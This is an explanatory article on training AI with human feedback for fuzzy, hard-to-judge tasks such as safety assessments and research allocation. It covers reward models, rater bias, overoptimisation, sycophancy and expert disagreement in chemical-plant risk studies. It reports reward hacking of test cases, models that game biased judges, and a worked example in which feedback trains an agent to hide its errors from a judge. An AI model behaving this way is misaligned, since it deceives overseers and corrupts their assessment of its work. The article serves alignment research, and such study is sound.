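# Training AI on fuzzy tasks with human feedback, and where it breaks down

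## Fuzzy tasks and how human feedback becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models using people's judgements as the source of reward. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Sometimes a program can compute the score, as when a game ends in a win or a loss. Developers turned to human judgement for tasks that offer no such score, such as summarising an article or writing a helpful reply. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF can also teach a model to do tasks whose results people are bad at judging.

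Tasks differ widely in how easily an answer can be checked. If someone writes a proof of a theorem in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that tests every step against the rules of logic) accepts or rejects it, and mathematicians will agree with the verdict. It is much harder to check a decision about whether a company may release a new AI model. The reviewer has scores on honesty tests, transcripts of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and measurements of the model's internal workings, but no program can turn these results into the right answer. Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same evidence. Serious harm from the released model would settle their disagreement, but the purpose of the review is to prevent that harm.

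### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is near the crisp end, and working out what a research paper implies is near the fuzzy end.

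*Good Benchmarks* (2026) sets a stricter standard for crisp tasks used to test AI models. A program must be almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions. The task description must also be complete enough that two experts, each writing a checking program from it alone, would write programs that accept the same solutions. "Make this game more fun" fails this standard because each expert would have to invent their own idea of fun.

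That test concerns the criterion, not how well people judge, though discussions of fuzzy work often confuse the two. In the Institute's example of recognising a bus in a picture, nobody can write down a rule that sorts pictures with buses from those without, so the task is fuzzy. Yet people do it almost without error, and their labels make excellent training data. Conversely, a test suite can settle whether a piece of code works even when a programmer who can only read the code gets it wrong. RLHF can cope with a missing rule but has much more trouble with mistaken judges.

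The third term, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", means a task without clear evaluation criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random errors tend to cancel as more judges vote, but if the judges share a mistaken idea about what good work looks like, a larger panel repeats the mistake with more confidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although the evidence for it was lacking.

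The term "fuzzy tasks" is recent, and its meaning has changed. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used it for work such as giving health advice, where no simple algorithm generates an adequate training signal. She contrasted this with Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero could learn from wins and losses alone, and so could surpass its makers without anyone having to recognise a good move. Jan Leike (2024), in a July talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the problem as a yes-or-no question whose true answer exists but is usually out of the trainer's reach, such as whether a statement is true or whether anyone came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions. Leike, who has worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, published a post called "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" that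 November. Bowkis and colleagues credit the post for their spectrum, and in May 2026 they put hard-to-supervise tasks at the centre of their argument.

So a task can be fuzzy because a machine cannot compute the score, because experts disagree, or because the true answer cannot be observed, and none of these means that people judge it wrongly. Writing, for example, is a fuzzy task that models do well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing reliably, so we should expect ordinary training on human feedback to produce this skill, and it is little evidence about tasks where the feedback misleads.

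A single job can include both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Automated red teaming, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, requires judgement even though it looks like a crisp job for software. A person or a model must choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenario, interpret the transcript and decide how to present the result, and each choice affects what readers conclude about safety.

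### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, in most cases, to imitate examples of good answers. The trainers give it a prompt and sample two or more outputs. A person reads them and says which is better. Trainers ask for comparisons because people use numerical scales inconsistently. One judge may give an answer seven out of ten where another gives it five, and the same judge's scoring can drift over an afternoon.

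The comparisons then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, the trainers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the judge's choice. If output A's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and adding 100 to every reward for a given prompt would not change any prediction.

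Now the reward model stands in for the judges. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them in far greater numbers than people could read, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Left alone, this process would push into regions where the reward model has seen no comparisons and its scores are guesswork. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For an output y, the quantity to maximise is

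r(y) − β × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 2.3β. Averaged over the model's outputs, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one lets it chase the reward.

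This procedure never checks which answer is correct. Suppose A is right and B is wrong. On a noisy task, judges make random mistakes but still choose A 60% of the time, so a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The reward favors the right answer even though the judges are unreliable. On a hard-to-supervise task, B might be better written, and 80% of judges might choose it. The fitted reward then scores B higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make both estimates more precise, but the second would still favor the wrong answer.

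Developers don't need a reward model for crisp tasks. They can base the reward on whether code passes a test suite or a final answer matches a known one. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that RLHF instead optimises a proxy, what looks good to people, and that a model trained on it for too long learns to game the reward model (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said real reinforcement learning would need a goal like winning a game, and asked what that could be for summarising an article or telling a joke. He also said that nobody had convincingly shown such training in an open domain at scale. That claim soon became outdated, since reinforcement learning became a much larger part of model training over the following year.

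A verifiable reward avoids the judge's errors, but the check can still be wrong. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's early models with heavy reinforcement learning, "loves hacking test cases", meaning that it gets code to pass the tests without solving the problem. Some developers now combine the two kinds of reward by scoring an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks the criteria that have a fixed target, such as a particular time of day, and a grader that understands language judges the rest, which the paper labels fuzzy.

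### Two tasks that matter

The decision about releasing a model depends on what the Institute calls an overall safety assessment. For Bowkis and colleagues, this is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. The same kind of estimate could be made for other dangers. The assessment may take the form of a structured argument, a risk report or a single expert's opinion. In each case, the assessor has to make two judgements that cannot be checked against a known answer. The first is how well a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. Much of the evidence is indirect and comes from honesty tests, probes of a model's internals, and experiments on smaller models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. The second is how far the results depend on the same assumptions, because ten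 experiments that all rely on one doubtful assumption are much weaker evidence than ten that do not.

Feedback on these judgements comes late and may be dangerous to get. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a drug to a patient tests it directly, but a bad drug can kill the patient. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. Griffin thinks developers can move gradually from safe to direct feedback when training commercial skills. They can train a model to trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, then to raise the value of a whole company, and learn something at each step without losing too much. He doubts that safety research on very powerful systems allows such intermediate steps, since nobody can release a misaligned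 superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training. Bowkis and colleagues argue against training directly on human approval partly because of this lack of safe feedback.

Even a harmless outcome is weak evidence about how risky a release was. If one assessor puts the chance of disaster at 2% and another at 20%, the first expects a harmless release with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.80. One harmless release is therefore only slight evidence for the lower estimate, although the difference between the two estimates might well decide whether a sensible company goes ahead.

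Resource allocation, the other target task, means dividing money, staff or computing power among lines of work whose value nobody yet knows. Bowkis and colleagues list one version of it, steering a body of research, among the important hard-to-supervise tasks. It requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Resource allocation is also becoming more important. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, which leaves choosing directions and turning vague worries into precise questions as the main bottleneck.

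This skill is hard to learn from results because nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for only one of two projects. It picks the first, and two years later it has a respectable result. Whether the choice was good depends on how the second project would have turned out, and nobody ran it. Records of past decisions contain outcomes only for funded projects, and the funders chose those projects using the same taste that the trained model is supposed to improve on.

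A funder can fill part of this gap by paying for small pilots of both projects, or by picking some proposals by lot and seeing how they do. Much of resource allocation is therefore expensive to check, whereas a safety assessment is dangerous to check, and the two should be treated separately. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual division into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, and one reader of the post expects AI to take over the merely expensive tasks much sooner than the others. Griffin similarly says that in research to make models more capable, an idea is hard to judge in isolation, but benchmark scores eventually show whether it was good. Pilots and later results help less when the competing projects are themselves safety research, because the value of that research depends partly on whether it would prevent a disaster,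 which is dangerous to check.

### Treating judgement as something to train

One response to these problems is to collect judgements from the best people available, train a model on them, measure how well it does, find where it fails, and improve the data or the method. Leike recommended roughly this in 2024. The crudest version is to gather a lot of human feedback and hope that the model generalises. Leike said that he had been sceptical of this himself, but that researchers "should actually run the experiment". By 2026 he had more specific suggestions. In *Alignment is not solved*, he proposes that researchers write a rubric for a piece of research, optimise against it, and refine it until models find it hard to exploit. If models lack research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions are worth pursuing, he suggests that trainers collect examples of it, or let the models try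 many ideas and filter the findings afterwards.

He says his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and did not make much progress. The team's best guess is that reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct labels, so techniques that help a judge reason made little difference.

The guess shows that the programme's plan to "measure" and "improve" depends on some way to tell a better answer from a worse one without simply asking the same judges again. Leike lists several ways. Sometimes one can check the outcome, for example by running the code. Sometimes one can pay people who know more than the judges in the experiment and treat their verdict as the truth, a design known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. He concedes that neither will always work, because at some point there are no better experts to hire, and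 nobody wants to find out whether an agent's actions would hurt someone by running the trial. He also proposes planting a flaw in an answer and checking whether the judge prefers the original. The experimenter need not know how good the original was, because the altered copy is almost certainly worse. The planted flaws have to resemble natural ones, which Leike calls quite difficult. Applied to a safety assessment, this method would show whether a judge notices an error that someone thought to insert, but not whether the original estimate of 2% should have been 20%.

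Another option is to take expert agreement as the standard. Anthropic did this in TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the one that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, and estimates that a human researcher agrees with the labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model that scores well on TASTE has learned which proposals these researchers favour. Its score doesn't show whether those proposals were the better investments, which depends on their results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting results from research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that the answer exists but the model has not read it. An experimenter can then score the model's forecast against what happened, though only for projects that somebody chose to carry out.

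## Theory of optimising against flawed judgement

Suppose a panel of people scores a report out of 100. Each person's score has three parts:

score = quality + shared error + individual error

If raters' errors are independent and typically about 10 points, averaging 100 scores leaves an error of about 1 point, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. If every rater also gives 5 extra points for confident prose, those 5 points stay in the average however large the panel is.

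*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. A trainer samples runs of the model and uses their rewards to estimate how to adjust it. More runs make the estimate less noisy, but if the rewards are systematically biased, the estimate converges on the adjustment that increases quality and bias together. A bias does no harm if the model cannot influence it. For example, training is unaffected if judges give every report 5 points too many, since it depends only on differences between rewards. But if judges give 5 extra points for confident prose, the model can learn to write more confidently.

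The same paper finds that when rating errors are purely random and some noise remains at any price, a developer does best to buy the cheapest ratings and average over more runs. That plan fails if the cheap raters share a bias. Checking whether the raters agree won't expose this bias, because people with the same bias agree more. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can produce such a bias. For example, a whole team might come to prefer short answers at the end of a long shift.

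### Picking the best of 100 reports

Even a large shared bias need not make optimisation harmful. Suppose the judges score reports like this:

score = quality + b × polish

Here quality and polish are independent standard normal variables, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a report's polish does not help predict its quality. The number b is the weight the judges mistakenly give to polish. A model writes 100 reports, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, is a simple alternative to reinforcement learning.

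The highest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the winner's score averages 2.51 × √(1 + b²). Quality accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + b²) of the variance in scores and, on average, the same fraction of the winner's score. The winner's average quality is therefore 2.51/√(1 + b²), and its average polish is b times that.

| Weight on polish (b) | Winner's average quality | Winner's average polish |
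|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

In every row the winner is better than the average report, whose quality is 0. Judges who care twice as much about polish as about quality still pick reports more than one standard deviation above average. Harder optimisation raises quality further, although the bias wastes much of the effort spent on selection. With b = 2, the winner among 10,000 reports has an average quality of 1.72.

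Random error can lower the winner's quality just as much. If the judges ignored polish but their scores included random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the winner's quality would again be 1.12. Averaging the scores of 100 independent judges would cut the noise to 0.2 and raise the winner's quality to 2.46. If all 100 judges overrated polish instead, averaging their scores would leave the winner's quality at 1.12.

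These results depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, and one billionaire can dominate the average of a crowd. If rewards are distributed this way, a model can raise its average reward to any level by occasionally producing an output with an enormous error. This requires so little change from the starting model that the usual penalty for drifting from it stays close to zero, and average quality need not improve at all. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

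Kwa and colleagues sampled outputs from two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme rewards and found little. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but the good result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably are not.

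### When polish takes effort

In the best-of-100 example polish costs nothing. A model working to a time or length limit may have to give up quality to get it. Suppose the model has 10 hours, and each hour adds either one point of quality or one point of polish. If it spends h hours on quality, then

score = h + b × (10 − h)

With b = 0.9, every hour moved from polish to quality raises the score by 0.1, so the best-scoring policy (a policy is a model's way of choosing what to do) spends all 10 hours on quality, as it would if the judges were unbiased. With b = 1.1, the best-scoring policy spends all 10 hours on polish, and quality falls to zero. If the model initially divided its time evenly, training has lowered quality by 5 points.

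The switch is so sudden because each hour adds as much as the last. But the first hour of checking a report usually finds more errors than the tenth. If quality and polish each grow with the square root of the hours spent on them, the best-scoring policy spends a share 1/(1 + b²) of its time on quality, which is 2 hours out of 10 when b = 2. Quality now falls gradually as b rises, but a model that began with an even split still ends up producing lower-quality work than it did at the start whenever b is above 1.

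Biased feedback makes a model worse only if the judges share the bias, the model can produce more of what they overrate, and doing so lowers quality by more than the rest of the training raises it.

Limited effort also affects which mistakes survive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a draft safety report contains ten mistakes that reviewers would notice and ten that they would not. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes the first ten. The report is now better, but the reviewers' failure to find mistakes is no evidence that none remain.

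Judges sometimes overrate a mistake, such as sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation makes sycophancy more common. In the ideal case, training with a drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(t × r), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and t, one divided by the strength of the penalty, measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(t × r) is higher among answers that agree with the user than among those that correct the user.

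When optimisation is weak, comparing average rewards is enough to predict whether training makes a behaviour more or less common. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to rare answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the effect. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% earn 0 and the most flattering 1% earn 6. At an optimisation strength of t = 0.5, training reduces agreement to 15%. At t = 1 it raises agreement to 32%, and at t = 2 to 98%. A developer who tried only t = 0.5 would conclude that the feedback discourages sycophancy.

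Shapira and colleagues report that reward gaps of this kind are common in practice and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration the team considered. They also derive a correction, the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from growing. Applying it requires some way to recognise the unwanted agreement. The same method could correct other biases, but only ones that somebody has already identified.

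### Overoptimising a reward model

In RLHF, a reward model scores outputs in place of the human judges, and it adds errors of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of these errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

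The gold score first rose and then fell, even while the proxy score was still going up. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. They found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

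The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. Roughly, α measures how much the model gains at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 outputs corresponds to a d of about 1.9. The team chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fit in a new test with n up to 60,000.

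The best-of-100 example doesn't explain why the gold score falls, because quality never falls in that example. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score also never falls when the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and conclude that their proxies must have had some other kind of error. They mainly attribute the fall to optimisation producing outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping.

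Better proxies delayed the problem. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Penalising the model for drifting only stopped it earlier on the same curve, though the paper notes that this result may depend on its settings. The paper also calculates that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, if the constants stay the same in each round and the distances add up.

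Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

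Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

They derive this from a model much like the best-of-100 example, in which comparisons help to pick the best of many normally distributed options. The smaller of the two budgets limits the gain. Once log M is the limit, allowing more divergence brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Extra comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

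To test the rule, they varied the number of comparisons over that same range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best scores closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The trend also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. They selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a language model on the rewards.

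The noise in that last test was random. None of these experiments shows what happens when the labels are systematically wrong, because the experimenters define the gold model's scores as correct. If the gold model overrated polish, a proxy that learned to do the same would count as accurate. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. New comparisons can correct a proxy's errors on unfamiliar outputs, but if they come from the same biased judges, the proxy will learn the same bias.

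### Judges who see only part of the work

A judge who has sound values and isn't swayed by polish can still reward the wrong thing because they lack information. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in this situation. In its model, the judge sees an observation, such as the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then finds the policy whose runs look best to the judge.

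Suppose an agent has to install a piece of software, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 points, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user will waste time discovering it later. When the log shows neither success nor an error, the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation, which would be worth 0. Suppose the judge considers both equally likely and so values such a log at −3.

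| Agent's policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | 3.5 | 2.0 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. With these numbers, this happens unless the judge thinks the chance of a cover-up is at least five in six. Nothing is wrong with the judge's values, and collecting more comparisons will not help.

Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy. A policy shows it if it looks better to the judge than the reference policy does and makes the judge overestimate its results by more on average. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intentions. A policy shows overjustification if it reduces the judge's underestimation of its results but achieves less than the reference policy. For example, if the judge distrusts an empty log even when everything went well, the agent may learn to print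 pages of detail that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines what the judge sees. If the policy that looks best to the judge looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy. The problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, a judge who knew that the agent always hides its errors would not be fooled by an empty log. They call that case unrealistic.

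A more practical remedy is to work out what the judge believed. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball because people watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. If the trainers had known this, they could have treated the praise as a reward for grasping, not hovering. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four toy cases where they knew the judge's beliefs exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four. The corrected method chose the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

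The failure happened because judges with different values can give identical feedback. In the team's software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the judge's choices can't show whether the judge minds the suppression.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach less demanding. It describes a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand is holding the ball", each with a strength, because people don't hold beliefs about every step an agent took. The judge attaches a value to each feature and adds up the values of the features that seem to be present. If every video leads the judge to believe in both features equally, the ratings reveal only the sum of their values. One video in which the hand is plainly near the ball but not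 holding it would separate the two values. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

This still requires knowing which features the judge uses and how the judge mistakes them. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building one from a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, and applying it to safety assessments looks hard. For example, if a reviewer wrongly believes that ten experiments are independent, a developer can correct for the error only if they have some way to represent it, and they may well share the belief.

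### Whether judging is easier than doing

The main reason to expect human judgement to hold up is that checking work is often easier than producing it. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take half an hour. Leike applied this idea to AI training in his 2024 talk and claimed it holds "in particular for alignment research". If he is right, people can train a model to do better research than they could do themselves. AI assistants can make judging easier still, for example by pointing out flaws. A programmer can usually confirm a bug once somebody points to the line, even if the bug was very hard to find.

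Leike's own test of this was inconclusive. His team at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and the model missed fewer of the bugs that people had deliberately inserted. The team then asked people to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. Those who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He expected that a stronger critic might show a clearer effect.

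John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in 2021 to Cotra's proposal to practise on models that know more than their judges. He thinks people often don't understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions, let alone to evaluate a design. His example is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows roughly what the deal should achieve, and the lawyer knows the law. The owner can read every word of the contract without noticing that it omits a clause that will matter in three years. People have had this problem for centuries, and Wentworth sees no good solution in practice. He would expect an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a much better one. He adds that most of what people value is so obvious to them that they don't think of it until somebody points it out, so they are unlikely to list it as a requirement.

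Cotra agreed that work that merely looks good is a major problem. She said this was a reason to run such experiments, because trying to get expert-quality results from non-expert judges could produce the missing ideas.

Leike and Wentworth have different kinds of checking in mind. A critic helps when a single flaw is enough to decide the case, because the judge then needs to check only that flaw. An overall safety assessment also requires an estimate of how likely it is that no serious flaw remains, which a critic that finds nothing does not provide. The objection about contracts applies fully here, since the reviewer may not know what is missing from the evidence. To evaluate resource allocation, the judge would need to know how the unfunded projects would have turned out, and pointing out flaws in a proposal provides only part of that information.

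Even where judging a report is easier than writing one, the feedback may not be safe to optimise. In the 10-hour example, the outcome depended only on whether b was above 1. Judges who couldn't write such a report themselves might be very good at telling strong reports from weak ones in an ordinary batch, yet still overrate polish enough to ruin a model trained on their scores.

### The unknown size of the bias

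The formula does not determine the value of b, and changing b from 0.9 to 1.1 turned a harmless bias into a ruinous one. Estimating b requires an experiment with a measure of quality that does not come from the judges.

The same gap appears in work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) wants assumptions about human error that are reasonable in advance and that experiments can verify. One such assumption is that the judge is wrong no more often than some limit ε. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Studies of human judges measure how often people err on questions with known answers. To use that figure in a safety assessment, experimenters have to assume that people make the same errors, about as often,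 on questions that nobody can check.

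## Studies of how well people judge safety and allocate resources

Engineers have assessed the safety of dangerous plants for decades, and scientists have spent at least as long deciding which research to fund. Both groups rarely learn the right answer, but researchers can still give the same case to several experts who work separately and compare their conclusions. If two estimates of an accident rate differ by a factor of 10,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of 100 or more, whatever the true rate is. Disagreement therefore shows the minimum size of the error, but experts who agree may still be far from the truth because they may all have made the same mistake.

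### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European ASSURANCE project ran such an exercise between 1998 and 2001. Seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research organisation TNO, analysed the same ammonia store, which feeds a fertiliser plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. Each team then worked out how ammonia could escape, how often that would happen and how far a lethal cloud would spread. Six teams estimated probabilities, and the seventh counted the independent safeguards that would have to fail. All seven also analysed a common list of eleven accidents.

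The first estimates differed enormously, partly because the teams made different assumptions about basic details. For example, they assumed different lengths of pipe, and some treated a pipe as always in use when it carried ammonia for only part of the year. The coordinators then fixed these details, and the teams recalculated. For each accident, the table shows the highest estimate of its yearly frequency divided by the lowest.

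| Accident | First round | After fixing the details |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipe disappeared. Disagreement about the truck arm barely shrank, because one team's estimate was far above the rest. That team had split the accident into four causes, including a truck moving while still connected. It found failure data for only one cause and had to guess the other three, which made up most of its total. Without this team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. The team may still be right, since a lack of data on moving trucks is no reason to count the risk as zero. The spread for the truck's tank grew because another team raised its estimate about 600-fold.

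Fixing the details also made some estimates agree exactly. Three teams now put the chance of a major leak from an 8-inch pipe at 9 in 10 million per year. A generic rate of one rupture per 10 million metres of pipe per year gives this figure for 10 metres of pipe in use 8,000 hours a year. If that rate doesn't suit this plant, all three estimates are wrong, and comparing them cannot reveal the error.

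The teams disagreed about consequences too. They calculated how far the gas would travel at a concentration that kills 1% of people in half an hour. For a ruptured pressurised tank, their answers ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, which would leave a town planner unsure where to allow housing. For a ship's tank, they ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, largely because the teams didn't know how much ammonia evaporates when it spills on water. The teams also interpreted the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some took it to mean that the whole tank vanished at once, while others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held.

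The teams agreed more on how the accidents ranked by likelihood than on the numbers. The six teams that estimated probabilities were nearly unanimous about which accidents were most and least likely. They ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, but the team that counted safeguards ranked it among the most likely because its method did not account for how reliable each safeguard was.

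Estimates can also vary widely without changing a decision. To bring out differences, the coordinators invented a dense population around the store. The teams' estimates of how many people an accident would kill at a frequency of once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000. A Dutch criterion for tolerable risk allows only 10 deaths at that frequency, so every team found the invented site unacceptable.

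Experts may not realise how uncertain their estimates are. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave a margin of error. Those margins were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

### Arguing that a system is safe

The ASSURANCE teams had no particular reason to want the store to pass, but a company seeking approval has a reason to want its system to pass, and it often writes the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and his 2009 Nimrod Review concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed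 the fire hazard. He found that the people involved had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

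Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one records doubts and contrary evidence, and that independent reviewers should look for flaws in its argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want the people who write safety cases to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming that a system is safe.

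The Nimrod accident shows that this bias can ruin a safety case, but not how often it does so or whether Leveson's alternative would do better. To help settle this, researchers could plant a hazard in a system's design, ask some teams to argue that the system is safe and others to find out how it could fail, and compare how many teams in each group notice the hazard. Asking every team to defend the system would be less informative, since the task would bias them all in the same direction.

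### Two committees, the same papers

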